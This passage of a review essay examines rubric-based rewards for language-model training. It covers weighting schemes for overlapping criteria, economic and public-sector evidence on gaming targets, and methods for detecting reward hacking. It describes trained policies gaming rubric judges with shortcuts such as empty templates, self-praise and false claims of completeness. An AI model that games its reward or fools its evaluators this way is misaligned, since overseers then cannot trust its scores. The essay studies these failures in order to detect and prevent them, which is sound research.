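The bound concerns correlated errors, but the method estimates Σ from the verdicts without knowing which are wrong. Verdicts also agree when several criteria correctly detect the same good work. Whitening discounts that agreement too, so it would reduce the weight of reliable, varied checks as well as that of copies.

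On 350 difficult pairs of responses from the benchmark JudgeBench, GPT-4o's accuracy was 70.0% with equal weights and 73.3% with whitened weights. The difference is only about 12 pairs, but whitening also added 2.5 points on a benchmark of 10,200 human preferences, and another judge showed similar gains on both. When the generator ran for longer, until the filters had rejected 20 proposed criteria instead of 15, accuracy fell to 66.3% with equal weights but was still 73.1% with whitened weights. This result is the most relevant to overlap, because the paper suggests that the additional criteria were more correlated, which whitening could correct for.

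Better accuracy on such pairs doesn't show that the reward is harder to game. The responses in the pairs came from models that hadn't trained on the rubric, so a shortcut may appear in too few of them to affect accuracy. The bound also assumes that every criterion favours the better response on average, and training can break that assumption. Once the policy learns to satisfy "well organised" with an empty template, the criterion may favour the worse response, and correlations measured before training wouldn't reveal this.

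The paper also reports that reward rose by about 160% when a 4-billion-parameter policy trained with whitened weights, compared with 10–20% for older ways of writing rubrics. The policy was trained to maximise this reward, so successful gaming would raise it too. Percentage gains also look larger under a strict rubric, because scores start lower. A rise from 0.20 to 0.52 is 160%, while a rise from 0.70 to 0.80 is 14%. The method's rubrics probably start with low scores, since it splits any criterion that more than two sample responses satisfy.

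BiGGen Bench, a separate benchmark that tests a range of general abilities, gives better evidence. Whitened weights scored 82.8% there against 81.3% for equal weights with that policy, and 71.1% against 68.6% with a larger one. These gains in quality are modest, and the paper didn't measure gaming.

*Not All Criteria Matter* shows that accuracy on fixed pairs can be a poor guide to training. It compared whitened weights with equal weights and with its own method, which asks a model to pick the more important criterion in every pair of criteria and calculates weights from the answers. Whitening was more accurate than equal weights on all six sets of response pairs, by 0.9 to 2.7 percentage points. But when the researchers used the weights in the reward for training a 7-billion-parameter policy, whitening did slightly worse on Arena-Hard, winning 55.5% of comparisons against 56.2% for equal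 weights.

Whitening still beat equal weights in 13 of 15 comparisons across three policies and five measures. Importance weights beat both in all 15, even though they don't discount overlap. If the model rates two overlapping criteria as equally important, both keep their full weight. A low rating reduces the weight of each copy of a repeated item, but the copies still add up. If the model rated the other six items twice as important as "well organised", the template would earn 8% of the weight when the rubric states that item once and 25% when it states it four times.

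Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MatrixReward*, calculate new weights for every group of responses during training. A judge compares each pair of responses on each criterion, which gives every response a win rate per criterion. The weight of criterion k is proportional to

σ_k × Σ (1 − ρ_kl)

where σ_k is the spread of its win rates, ρ_kl is their correlation with those on criterion l, and the sum runs over the other criteria. Shen and colleagues then combine these weights with the ones that the rubric's writer assigned.

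The two factors can have opposite effects on a criterion's weight when a shortcut spreads. Copies that the shortcut satisfies correlate strongly, which lowers their weight. But if half of the responses use the shortcut, these copies also separate the responses sharply, which raises σ and restores some of that weight.

MatrixReward also replaces the weighted average. It builds an imaginary best response from the highest weighted win rate on each criterion and an imaginary worst response from the lowest, then rewards a response for being closer to the best and further from the worst. The distances are Euclidean, so one large shortfall counts for more than several small ones with the same total. This makes it harder for a response to offset a serious failure with several minor successes. Grouping has much the same effect, but it relies on all-or-nothing verdicts, which MatrixReward doesn't use.

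An 8-billion-parameter policy trained this way had a mean score of 63.0 over four benchmarks. The score was 60.2 when the researchers used only the writer's weights, and 59.8 when they kept the new weights but returned to a weighted average. Both changes seem to matter. However, the same model was the judge in training and on the benchmarks, so a policy that had learned to exploit the judge's preferences would also have scored well. The rubrics also had only three to five criteria, and the instructions for writing them forbade duplicates, so there was little overlap to correct.

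### Inferring quality from the pattern

Yazdani and colleagues' method, Rubric Response Theory, uses the model from educational testing described earlier instead of adding up the verdicts. In that model, each criterion has a difficulty and a discrimination. A small network predicts both values from the text of the prompt and the criterion, and the researchers update it during training as the policy improves. The reward is the quality z that best explains all of a response's verdicts together, given that extreme values of z are unlikely to begin with.

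A criterion that distinguishes sharply between good and poor responses counts for more, and how much it counts also depends on the response's verdicts on the other criteria. Two responses that meet the same number of criteria can therefore earn different rewards.

Copies undermine this method because it assumes that verdicts are independent given the response's quality. It calculates the probability of a pattern of verdicts by multiplying one factor per criterion, so four copies contribute the same factor four times. Suppose every criterion has a discrimination of 1, quality has a prior variance of 1, and the other six criteria in the example are equally difficult. If a response meets three of those six, meeting "well organised" raises its inferred quality by 0.29 when the rubric states that criterion once and by 0.90 when it states it four times. The effect roughly triples, about the same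 as under a plain sum.

Fitting the model could make the problem worse. Copies predict one another almost perfectly, so the fitted model may give them a higher discrimination, as if they were unusually precise measures of quality. A penalty that pulls discrimination towards 1 should limit this but wouldn't remove it. Yazdani and colleagues suggest modelling the dependence between criteria directly, which would address the cause.

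Averaged over four sets of rubrics, a 4-billion-parameter policy met 1.7 percentage points more criteria when trained on inferred quality than on the usual weighted share. For two other policies, the difference was 0.2 points or less. The same judge supplied the training reward and marked these tests, so they can't show whether a policy learned to exploit that judge. On HealthBench and ResearchQA, which use rubrics from outside the training data, the gain was between 0.1 and 0.7 points. Training on inferred quality also produced shorter responses in all 12 combinations of policy and dataset, which is consistent with less padding, but each combination had only one training run per reward.

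The method can also reduce the amount of judging by choosing which criteria to mark. After each verdict, it updates its estimate of quality and picks the criterion that should add the most information to that estimate. A policy trained with half of the criteria marked scored within 0.1 points of one trained on the usual reward with all of them marked. But a copy of a just-marked criterion has nearly the same predicted difficulty and discrimination, so the method will often rank it almost as highly as the original. In a rubric with many restatements, much of the limited marking could go to criteria that repeat earlier ones.

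## Have overlapping indicators kept people from gaming targets?

Employers, schools and governments judged people on several indicators at once long before anyone trained a model on a rubric. Economic theory predicts that a second indicator will discourage gaming if honest work improves both indicators and no easy trick improves both. Case studies of real targets broadly fit this prediction, but none compares people judged on a few indicators with people judged on many that measure the same things.

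### Effort goes to what is measured

When a school district pays teachers according to their students' test scores, teachers may work harder, or they may neglect whatever the tests leave out. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) model this problem with a worker who divides effort among several tasks. The employer can't observe the effort, only noisy measures of some of its results, and bases the wage on them.

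In one of their examples, a builder renovating a house divides time between working quickly, which the owner can measure, and working carefully, which the owner can't. The example assumes that the job is worthless without some care, that the builder finds an hour of either activity equally burdensome, and that the builder will work a certain number of hours for a fixed fee. The best contract then has no bonus for finishing on time, because any such bonus would reward only the hours spent on speed, and the builder would stop taking care.

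The proof doesn't depend on how accurately the owner measures speed. Extra measures of speed would therefore change nothing, but a measure of care might. Holmstrom and Milgrom don't discuss redundant measures, but this conclusion follows from their assumptions.

If teaching the tested skills only partly displaces other teaching, some bonus is worthwhile. Let B₁ and B₂ be the value of slightly more effort on the tested and untested skills, and let d be the amount of untested teaching that each extra unit of tested teaching displaces. The best bonus rate is then at most

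B₁ − dB₂

With B₁ = 1, B₂ = 0.8 and d = 0.5, the limit is 0.6. Noise in the test lowers the best rate below this, because teachers dislike pay that depends on luck. Extra tests of the same skills would reduce the noise and bring the best rate closer to 0.6, but only a test of the neglected skills could justify a rate above 0.6.

### When honest work beats separate tricks

Overlap can do more against faking a result than against neglecting a task. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) consider students who can study, cheat on a test or copy their homework from the internet. Studying raises both the test and homework marks, while cheating raises only the test mark and copying only the homework mark.

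Suppose that an hour of studying adds 2 points to each mark, an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test, and an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework. If only one mark counted, an hour of cheating or copying would raise the grade more than an hour of studying. But raising both marks by as much as an hour of studying does would take 80 minutes, 40 of cheating and 40 of copying. If each mark makes up half of the grade, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the grade, while an hour of cheating or copying adds 1.5. When marks rise in proportion to effort, as here, studying raises the grade most as long as each mark makes up less than two-thirds of it.

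The general condition depends on the cheapest mix of tricks that could replace one unit of honest work. If y_k is the effort spent on trick k, the cost of that mix is the smallest value of

Σ y_k, subject to Σ a_ki y_k ≥ h_i for every indicator i

where a_ki is what a unit of trick k contributes to indicator i, h_i is what a unit of honest work contributes, and no y_k is negative. If the smallest value is below 1, the person can fake the results with effort to spare, so no rule that rewards higher indicators will produce any honest work. If it is 1 or more, some set of weights makes honest work the best choice.

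The same calculation shows when overlapping criteria help. The table applies it to an invented example in which the checks test whether a response tells the parent to take the child who swallowed the battery to hospital. Each unit of honest work adds 2 to every check.

| Checks | Tricks available | Effort that replaces one unit of honest work | Can any weights favour honest work? |
|---|---|---|---|
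| One | One, worth 3 | 0.67 | No |
| Ten near-duplicates | One, worth 3 on every check | 0.67 | No |
| Two varied checks | A separate one for each, worth 3 | 1.33 | Yes |
| Three varied checks | A separate one for each, worth 3 | 2.00 | Yes |
| Two varied checks | The two separate tricks, plus one worth 2.5 on both | 0.80 | No |

Adding near-duplicate checks has no effect, because a trick that passes one also passes the others. When each check requires a different trick, faking takes more effort with every check added. But this benefit disappears if a single trick outperforms honest work on every check, even if it works less well on each one than a specialised trick would.

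Kleinberg and Raghavan give a commercial example of the favourable case. A review site might rank restaurants by their ratings and their number of visitors. A restaurant can buy good reviews or pay people to check in, but each trick improves only one indicator, while better food improves both.

They also prove that if any rule in a broad class can bring about honest work, a weighted sum can too. The class includes only rules under which it is always possible to raise the score by improving some indicator. That excludes all-or-nothing rules, so the result is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which requiring every check to pass blocked fakes that a sum rewarded. Their model also has no judging errors and assumes that the designer knows how well every trick works. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to pass/fail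 decisions and to people who don't fully know the rule.

### Uncertain weights

People who know exactly how their score is calculated can concentrate on whatever raises it with the least effort. Kleinberg and Raghavan doubt that keeping the rule secret is a lasting solution, because people learn about it by watching whom it rewards, and insiders gain an advantage over everyone else. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) studies a more open alternative, in which the employer announces two possible pay formulas but chooses between them by lottery, so the worker doesn't know which one will apply.

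In one model, a worker performs two tasks, one of which takes λ times as much effort as the other, and only the worker knows which is harder. One pay formula gives β per unit of measured output on the first task and kβ on the second, and another reverses the rates. The employer can't get both kinds of worker to put effort into both tasks by publishing linear formulas, even if workers can choose among several. A lottery between the two formulas can, because a worker who neglects one task risks being paid mainly for that task.

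If the worker puts some effort into both tasks, the difference between the two efforts is

ln[(λ − k) / (1 − kλ)] / (rβ(1 − k))

where r measures how much the worker dislikes risk. For example, let λ = 1.2, k = 0.5 and β = 1. With r = 20, the worker puts 0.34 units of effort into the easier task and 0.28 into the harder one. With r = 4, the efforts are 0.46 and 0.18. With r = 1, the worker ignores the harder task completely.

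The lottery has a cost, since the employer has to pay more to compensate workers for the uncertainty. Ederer and colleagues show that some published formula is better than the lottery unless three conditions hold:

- The worker knows something about the tasks that the employer doesn't.
- The worker dislikes risk enough to put effort into both tasks.
- The employer needs balanced effort enough to outweigh the worker's preference for one task.

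Even then, the lottery isn't always better. It is most likely to be better when the tasks are almost equally hard for the worker, or when measurement errors are small or similar on both tasks.

Ederer and colleagues also consider jobs with many tasks, where the employer rewards a random subset. This has much the same effect as the two-formula lottery, and it closely resembles Rubric Dropout, which ignores a random part of the rubric at each training step. But the economic argument doesn't transfer well to GRPO. A worker who is indifferent to risk does only the easier task, with or without the lottery, and GRPO has no clear equivalent of risk aversion, since it mostly favours whatever earns more than the group's average over many updates. If dropout reduces gaming, it probably does so for a different reason.

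### Fifty kinds of target in the English health service

Social scientists have long warned that indicators deteriorate once people have a reason to influence them. Campbell's law, usually traced to *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976), holds that the more a society relies on a number to make decisions, the more people will corrupt the number and distort the activity it was meant to monitor. (Campbell also recommended measuring each trait by several methods.) The economist Charles Goodhart made a similar point about Britain's attempts to control inflation with money supply targets.

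*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) examines the annual star ratings that the British government gave each public health care organisation in England from 2001. The government based the ratings on about 50 kinds of target and published them. Managers of organisations that did badly could lose their jobs.

Reported performance improved. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in hospital emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004. By March 2003, almost nobody in England was officially waiting more than a year for planned hospital treatment. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings, the figures were 10%, 16% and 22%.

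Some of the improvement came from gaming. The table gives examples and the evidence that exposed them.

| Target | What some organisations did | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulances reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within 8 minutes | Changed slower times to less than 8 minutes | A spike in recorded times at 8 minutes |
| Patients spend less than 4 hours in the emergency department | Kept patients waiting outside in ambulances | A health inspectorate's study |
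| Emergency admissions get a bed within 12 hours | Put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds | An inspectorate's review of one organisation |
| Patients get a first eye appointment quickly | Cancelled and delayed follow-up appointments | Clinical incident forms and a parliamentary inquiry |

At the hospital that delayed follow-up eye appointments, at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years because of the delays. The targets did not cover follow-up appointments, so the hospital could exploit this gap without falsifying any figures.

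Most of the 50 kinds of target covered different services or different aspects of care, so they mainly added coverage rather than redundancy. Some did overlap, such as the 4-hour and 12-hour limits on emergency waits, but these timed different parts of a patient's stay, which makes them closer to varied checks than to restatements. Many of the indicators shared a weakness, because much of the data came from the organisations that the government was rating. No single action satisfied all of the targets, but organisations found a separate trick for each of several targets and evidently considered this worth the effort.

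Some of the targets also conflicted. A hospital that kept ambulances waiting outside to protect its 4-hour figure could make it harder for the ambulance service to meet its 8-minute target, because a waiting ambulance can't answer another emergency call. This didn't stop the practice, perhaps because the hospitals and the ambulance service were separate organisations with their own ratings. In a rubric, conflicting criteria apply to the same response, so a trick that satisfies one at the expense of another should gain less reward.

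The best example of a varied check was a survey of patients, which didn't rely on the hospitals' own records. In 2002–03, official figures showed that 139 of 158 hospital organisations saw 90% of emergency patients within four hours, but only 69% of patients surveyed said they had been seen in that time. Two years later, the official figure was 96% and the survey figure was 77%. Patients may misjudge how long they waited, so the gap isn't a precise measure of gaming. However, hospitals couldn't change the survey results by editing their records, so the eight-point rise suggests that waiting times improved, though by less than the official figures implied.

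The studies that Bevan and Hood cite found gaming in 7% to 33% of organisations. Nobody audited the data systematically, so the true proportion is unknown. It is also unclear whether fewer targets would have led to more or less gaming. A high rating didn't guarantee good care, as one study found no relationship between hospitals' star ratings and the quality of their adult intensive care.

To reduce gaming, Bevan and Hood propose systematic audits of the data, random in-person inspections, and some uncertainty about how and when inspectors will measure performance. They compare this to speed cameras, since drivers may know where a camera is but not whether it is on or what speed triggers it. The government would still publish the procedure in advance and the details afterwards. Bevan and Hood don't recommend adding more indicators, and they cite Holmstrom and Milgrom to argue that neither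 a few good measures nor a larger number of poor ones can prevent serious distortion.

Bevan and Hood use the case of Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered at least 215 patients, to explain why a check can work on old records and fail once people know about it. Statistical monitoring of deaths, applied later to historical data, would have identified Shipman in 1988. But he seemed able to stop killing when under suspicion, so Bevan and Hood expect that he would have kept the number of deaths below a published threshold. The historical data were informative because Shipman hadn't acted with that test in mind, and held-out criteria are useful for the same reason.

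### Counting the same thing twice

Rankings combine indicators into one number, usually much as a rubric reward combines its criteria. *Weights and Importance in Composite Indicators*, from the European Commission's research centre, describes the common formula as a weighted average. In such an average, overlapping indicators can give one quality more influence than its published weight suggests, as overlapping criteria can in a rubric.

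Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Ratings and rankings*, measure an indicator's influence by how much of the variation in the final score it can account for on its own. If the relationship is linear, this is the square of the correlation between the indicator and the score. Take an invented university ranking with three equally weighted indicators that vary by the same amount: reputation among academics, reputation among employers, and class size. The two reputations correlate at 0.8, and neither correlates with class size. Each reputation can then account for 70% of the variation in the score, and class size for only 22%. (The figures add up to more than 100% because the reputations share much of their variation.)

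To give the three indicators equal influence, the designer would have to assign 47% of the weight to class size and 26% to each reputation indicator. Some goals can't be met with any set of weights, such as making reputation among employers half as influential as reputation among academics. Even with a weight of zero, reputation among employers would have 64% as much influence as reputation among academics, because the two are so closely correlated.

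Paruolo and colleagues examined five indices, including the Human Development Index and two well-known university rankings, and found that an indicator's stated importance often differed greatly from its actual influence. Because the indicators were correlated, changing the weights often could not make the two match.

This measure of influence doesn't directly show how easy a ranking is to game. If a university in the invented ranking improves its reputation among academics by one point and nothing else changes, its score rises by a third of a point, regardless of how the two reputations correlate elsewhere. If one publicity campaign improves both reputations by a point, the score rises by two-thirds of a point. Double counting helps someone gaming the ranking only when the same action affects both indicators, so a designer needs to know how actions change the indicators as well as how the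 indicators correlate.

Ederer and colleagues describe how some law schools gamed the ranking by the magazine *U.S. News*, which gave 40% of the weight to perceived quality, 25% to selectivity, 20% to graduates' success in finding work, and 15% to faculty resources. These schools cut their number of full-time students, which raised both the median admission test score and the median of students' earlier grades. The two medians are different kinds of evidence of students' ability, but a school can raise both by rejecting its weakest applicants, without improving its teaching.

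Law schools needed other tricks to raise the other indicators. Some created unnecessary jobs for their own graduates to increase the employment figure, and some heavily advertised their faculty's research to the magazine. *U.S. News* responded by signalling that it would be less open about its methods.

### Where the comparison with trained models breaks down

The distinction between shared and separate tricks applies to policies as well as people, but their limits differ. Kleinberg and Raghavan's students have limited time, so cheating takes time away from studying. A policy is limited mainly by the length of its response, so it can give correct advice on one point and use a trick on another, or add a claim that the response is complete. Even if overlapping checks make honest work worthwhile, the policy may still use tricks.

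A policy also gets far more attempts than a hospital, which received one star rating a year. A training run with 10,000 prompts and 16 responses to each produces 160,000 scored responses in a single pass. Hiding the rubric from the policy therefore gives little protection, because the updates still shift it towards responses that score well.

Many people limit their gaming because they care about the work or fear for their reputation. Bevan and Hood describe organisations that reported their own failures, or at least didn't manipulate their figures. They warn that such organisations may start gaming once they see that honesty puts them at a disadvantage. A policy has no career or reputation to protect, and rubric training can erode whatever good behaviour it learned before, as happened in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*.

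Holmstrom and Milgrom's fixed fee suggests that when a reward covers only part of what matters, weakening the incentive can be better than measuring the same part more precisely. Developers can weaken the incentive by stopping training early, or by penalising the policy for moving too far from the starting model, as Coste and colleagues did.

In other ways, a training designer has more control than a government or a magazine. The designer can keep every response and have a reference judge inspect any of them, without relying on the policy to report its own results. The designer can also replace criteria between training steps. A government that changed its targets every week would leave hospitals unable to plan, but a policy can be trained on new criteria without notice. Baldo and colleagues used this freedom to look for new penalties every five steps.

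## Does overlap expose gaming or hide it?

Overlapping criteria might help someone notice that a policy is gaming its reward, even if they don't prevent it. Suppose one criterion is that a response sends the child who swallowed a battery to hospital, and another is that it gives the parent no reason to wait at home. A response that passes one and fails the other deserves a closer look. Psychologists compare answers this way to find people who fill in questionnaires carelessly, and education researchers compare tests to find schools whose scores have risen more than their students' skills. But comparing criteria won't reveal a trick that satisfies all of them.

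### Consistency scales

The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI) is a long true/false questionnaire about symptoms, attitudes and behaviour. Psychologists often use it when people have reasons to distort their answers, as in custody disputes and disability claims. The second version, the MMPI-2, has 47 pairs of items with similar or opposite content, and a scale called VRIN counts contradictory answers to them, according to the University of Minnesota Press's *Interpretation of MMPI-2 Validity Scales* (2015).

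Each pair allows four combinations of answers. For 35 of the pairs, one combination counts as a contradiction, and for the other 12, two do. Someone who answers at random therefore scores about 15 on VRIN on average. A score more than three standard deviations above the norm makes the whole profile uninterpretable. Another scale, TRIN, uses 20 pairs with opposite content to catch people who answer "true" or "false" to nearly everything.

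In *Detection of Random Responding on the MMPI-2*, Berry, Wetter and colleagues tested VRIN and two other scales on an extreme form of careless answering. They took the question booklets away from some of the 180 students partway through, and those students filled in the rest of the answer sheet at random.

People who fake their answers can easily be consistent. A claimant who pretends to hear voices will say so on every item about voices. The MMPI therefore uses other scales to detect faking. One of them, FP, has 27 items that even psychiatric inpatients rarely endorse. A very high FP score with normal VRIN and TRIN scores indicates deliberate exaggeration. Consistency counts against the respondent here because it rules out random answering as an innocent explanation.

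In rubric training, the policy writes the response and the judge decides whether it meets each item, so contradictory verdicts mostly reveal mistakes by the judge. For example, a rubric could pair "Tells the parent to go to an emergency department now" with "Leaves it to the parent whether to go". A judge that marks both as met has probably misjudged at least one.

Reversed criteria like this would be most useful against a judge that marks nearly everything as met. *Evaluation of internal reliability in the presence of inconsistent responses* explains that giving the same answer to every item inflates a scale's measured reliability if all the items are worded in the same direction, but can lower it if some are reversed. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed, about 90% of the weight is on criteria that reward the presence of something, so a judge that was far too lenient could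 still look reliable.

*Careless responding detection revisited* recommends choosing pairs of items that correlate strongly in the answers of careful respondents. A rubric designer could similarly choose pairs using responses from before training, when shortcuts are rarer. But if a fluent response merely implies a hospital visit, the judge might wrongly decide both that it gives the instruction and that it doesn't leave the choice to the parent. The pairs would miss this error because the two verdicts are consistent.

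### Tests that carry no reward

When American states began to hold schools accountable for test results, researchers needed to know whether rising scores came from more learning or from score inflation, in which gains on one test don't carry over to other tests of the same skills. Kentucky's state test, KIRIS, was designed to measure much the same skills as the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test with low stakes for schools. Between 1992 and 1994, fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on KIRIS but fell slightly on NAEP. *The Validity of Gains in Scores*, a 1998 RAND study by Koretz and Barron, investigated how far Kentucky's large gains reflected real learning.

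RAND's *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* also began with a discrepancy between tests. The researchers had given their own tests in a small sample of Texas schools and noticed an unusual relationship between those results and the state's scores, so they compared state scores with NAEP scores across Texas.

These comparisons only work if the tests overlap, because scores on tests of different skills could diverge without any inflation. One test must also carry little or no reward. Schools have no reason to drill students for NAEP, so a trick that works only on the state test will create a gap between the two scores.

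The low-stakes test can mislead too. Kentucky's NAEP reading scores rose between 1994 and 1998, but some students with disabilities didn't take the 1998 test, which could have raised the average. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reports that a researcher compared the excluded students with similar students who had taken the state's reading test and concluded that the gain was as large as first reported. The earlier divergence therefore doesn't mean that Kentucky's students never improved.

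Different pass marks can also create a gap. Suppose every student improves by 0.2 standard deviations on two tests. The pass rate rises by 8 percentage points on the easier test, which half of them passed before, but by only 3 on the harder test, which 7% passed before. Criteria can also differ in difficulty, so a smaller gain on held-out criteria is only weak evidence of gaming. A fall on those criteria while the training reward rises is much stronger evidence.

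### The same scores can have two explanations

A designer who looks only at the rewarded criteria has no outside test for comparison. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone can't then reveal an error that all the judges share. They write judge j's score for a response as

r_j = q + b_j + e_j

where q is the response's quality, b_j is the judge's fixed offset for that prompt, and e_j is an error that varies between responses and averages zero. The proof has three steps:

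1. Choose any quantity h that varies between responses and averages zero, such as how confident each one sounds compared with the average.
2. Suppose that the true quality is q + h instead of q, and that every judge's error is e_j − h instead of e_j.
3. Add the parts together. The score is (q + h) + b_j + (e_j − h), which is r_j again.

All the scores stay the same, so every statistic calculated from them, including how much the judges disagree, also stays the same. But the judges' average error changes by −h.

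The table gives an example with three judges and two responses to the battery question. In both explanations, the second judge always scores one point too high and the third always scores one point too low.

| Response | Three judges' scores | Quality, if they share no error | Quality, if they share an error | Shared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curt, but sends the child to hospital | 6, 7, 5 | 6 | 8 | −2 |
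| Confident, but advises waiting | 8, 9, 7 | 8 | 6 | +2 |

The confident response is two points better if the first explanation is right and two points worse if the second is. Adding more judges with the same error wouldn't help us choose between the explanations, because they would agree with the first three.

The argument also applies to met/unmet verdicts. If a judge marks ten checks of one requirement as met, the verdicts are either all correct or all wrong, depending on whether the response meets the requirement.

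Avoiding this problem requires either evidence from outside the scores or an assumption about what produces them. Yazdani and colleagues' method, for example, assumes that quality is the only thing the verdicts have in common, which is false when the same shortcut influences several of them.

Low disagreement can even accompany the most dangerous errors. Suppose that J judges have equal offsets, and that their errors have variance σ² and correlate at ρ. Their expected disagreement, measured as the average squared distance from the panel's mean, is

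σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

Disagreement among the judges and the variance of the panel's mean error add up to σ², the error variance of each judge. So if σ² stays the same, any fall in disagreement raises the variance of the mean error by the same amount. With ten judges and σ² = 1, uncorrelated errors produce a disagreement of 0.90 and a mean error variance of 0.10, while errors with a correlation of ρ = 0.9 produce 0.09 and 0.91. Disagreement also falls when judges become more accurate, and we can't tell from the scores whether that has happened or their errors have become more correlated.

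Sending only disputed responses to a person or a stronger judge is a poor defence against shared errors, because it misses responses that fool the whole panel. It can still catch ambiguous responses and one judge's mistakes. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which reward models' disagreement was only weakly related to their errors, and choosing training examples by disagreement worked no better than choosing at random.

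### Why two references are better than one

A reference judge provides evidence from outside the panel, but its mistakes can look like an error shared by all the judges on the panel.

If the reference's score is q + η, judge j's measured error is e_j − η, ignoring the offset. Because −η is the same for every judge, it adds the variance of η to each judge's error variance and to the covariance between every pair of judges, but doesn't change how much the judges disagree.

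Afrin and Shihab correct for this with a second reference. They measure errors against each reference separately, then calculate the covariance between the two sets. For judges j and k, this is

E[(e_j − η₁)(e_k − η₂)] = E[e_j e_k]

where η₁ and η₂ are the references' errors and E means the average over many responses. Multiplying out the left side gives four products. The three that contain η₁ or η₂ average zero if the references' errors are unrelated to each other and to the judges' errors. In simulations, the correction recovered the true variance of the panel's mean error, 0.625, to within 0.002 at every level of noise.

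The references need to be independent, which is hard to ensure. If both references favour long answers, the product of their errors doesn't average to zero, and the correction leaves some false shared error behind. If the references and the judges all overrate confident responses, subtracting the reference scores cancels that error, so the judges look more accurate than they are. Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend references that work in different ways, such as a program that checks the final answer and a judge model from outside the panel.

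They have confirmed the correction only on simulated data. When they compared two reference models from different families, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on arithmetic problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, the kind of task that needs a rubric. So on the open-ended prompts, the references tended slightly to rank responses in opposite orders.

A guarantee based on the correction would also need a lot of data. With 80 arithmetic prompts, the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, while the typical estimate of the error variance was only 0.017. Afrin and Shihab estimate that useful precision would require roughly 100,000 pairs of responses.

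### Training makes rewarded criteria agree

Rewarding two overlapping checks can remove the disagreement between them that would have exposed a fake. Suppose a policy never says to take the child to hospital, and two checks both test for that instruction. Out of 20 responses, the judge wrongly passes one on both checks, three on only the first, and three on only the second. It fails the other 13 on both, so the checks disagree on six responses, or 30%.

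If each check carries half the weight, GRPO gives the response that passes both an advantage of +2.74, those that pass one +1.03, and the rest −0.69. The update therefore most strongly favours the fake that passes both checks, which produces no disagreement between them.

The table assumes that training continues until every response gets the full reward, but that the policy never learns to give the real instruction. It also assumes that the responses that pass the first check keep their original proportions when the designer rewards only that check.

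| Response | Before training | After rewarding both checks | After rewarding only the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes both checks | 5% | 100% | 25% |
| Passes only one | 30% | 0% | 75% |
| Passes neither | 65% | 0% | 0% |

Every response is still a fake in all three columns. Rewarding both checks eliminates the disagreement, while rewarding only the first raises it to 75%, because training no longer favours tricks that also pass the second. The held-out check would reveal much less if the easiest trick to learn satisfied both.

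### What has revealed gaming in training runs

Xia and colleagues trained a policy on chat rubrics, sorted the criteria into five dimensions, and found a warning sign in the verdicts that produced the reward. The total score kept rising while the policy's results on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard peaked and then declined. The score for communication style only levelled off, which might have meant only that little was left to improve.

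But the dimensions overlap, so a gain in one can prop up the score in another. To remove this effect, the researchers put the dimensions in order and subtracted from each the part that the earlier ones could predict. With two standardised dimensions, helpfulness H and style S, that correlate at ρ, the adjusted style score is

(S − ρH) / √(1 − ρ²)

Suppose ρ is 0.6 and helpfulness rises by one standard deviation while style stays the same. The adjusted style score then falls by 0.6/0.8, or 0.75.

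After the adjustment, communication style and factual reliability both clearly declined. The fall in the adjusted style score could mean only that style lagged behind the other dimensions, but scores on the conciseness criteria, which make up a third of the weight for communication style, also fell steadily when Xia and colleagues measured them separately. The policy had been listing irrelevant or repetitive content to satisfy other criteria.

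This method needs no extra judging, but it works only when gaming raises scores on some criteria and lowers them on others. If a response's claim to be complete fooled the judge on every criterion, all the scores would rise together.

Mahmoud and colleagues developed a warning sign that doesn't use a judge at all, called the self-internalisation gap. They show the policy the rubric and have it write ten responses to each of 300 prompts. They then compare the log-probability that the policy assigns to each response with and without the rubric:

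Δ = average of (ℓ_prompt − ℓ_rubric)

where ℓ is the average log-probability per token. A gap of −0.2, for example, means that removing the rubric makes each token about 18% less probable on average. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write, from the prompt alone, the way it would if it could read the rubric.

The responses written with the rubric make a good target. Even before training, the reference panel gave them 0.75 in medicine and 0.65 in science. In the runs with the weak judge, the policy never scored that high without seeing the rubric. Tricks that fool the weak judge probably don't make these responses more likely, which may be why the gap stopped closing in those runs.

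In the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97. Any two measures that rise early and then level off will correlate, so the timing of their peaks is better evidence. The gap peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score in every run, while the training judge's score always peaked at or near the end. With the weak medical judge and three sizes of policy, stopping at the gap's peak would have lost at most 0.13% of the panel's best score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the training judge's peak. Both losses are small.

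The gap can't measure what the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept shrinking until the end of training, but judges without the rubric usually preferred the untrained model's responses.

Wang and colleagues instead searched the training logs. Their detection agent is a language model with tools for reading responses and running calculations. It receives the prompts, rubrics, responses and total scores, but is not told about the bonus the researchers added for an irrelevant feature. The agent compares early and late responses, proposes a shortcut, counts how often it appears, and narrows down when it began to spread.

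The table compares its estimates with the step at which both the shortcut and its effect on the reward became noticeable. The ranges reflect 12 different definitions of "noticeable".

| Prompts and feature | Start of gaming (range) | Agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, well-wishing phrases | 68 (68–79) | 75 |
| Medical, particular words | 91 (91–95) | 86 |
| Instruction following, particular words | 116 (115–161) | 132 |
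| Instruction following, three-part format | 301 (301–443) | 383 |
| Medical, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 |
| Instruction following, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 |

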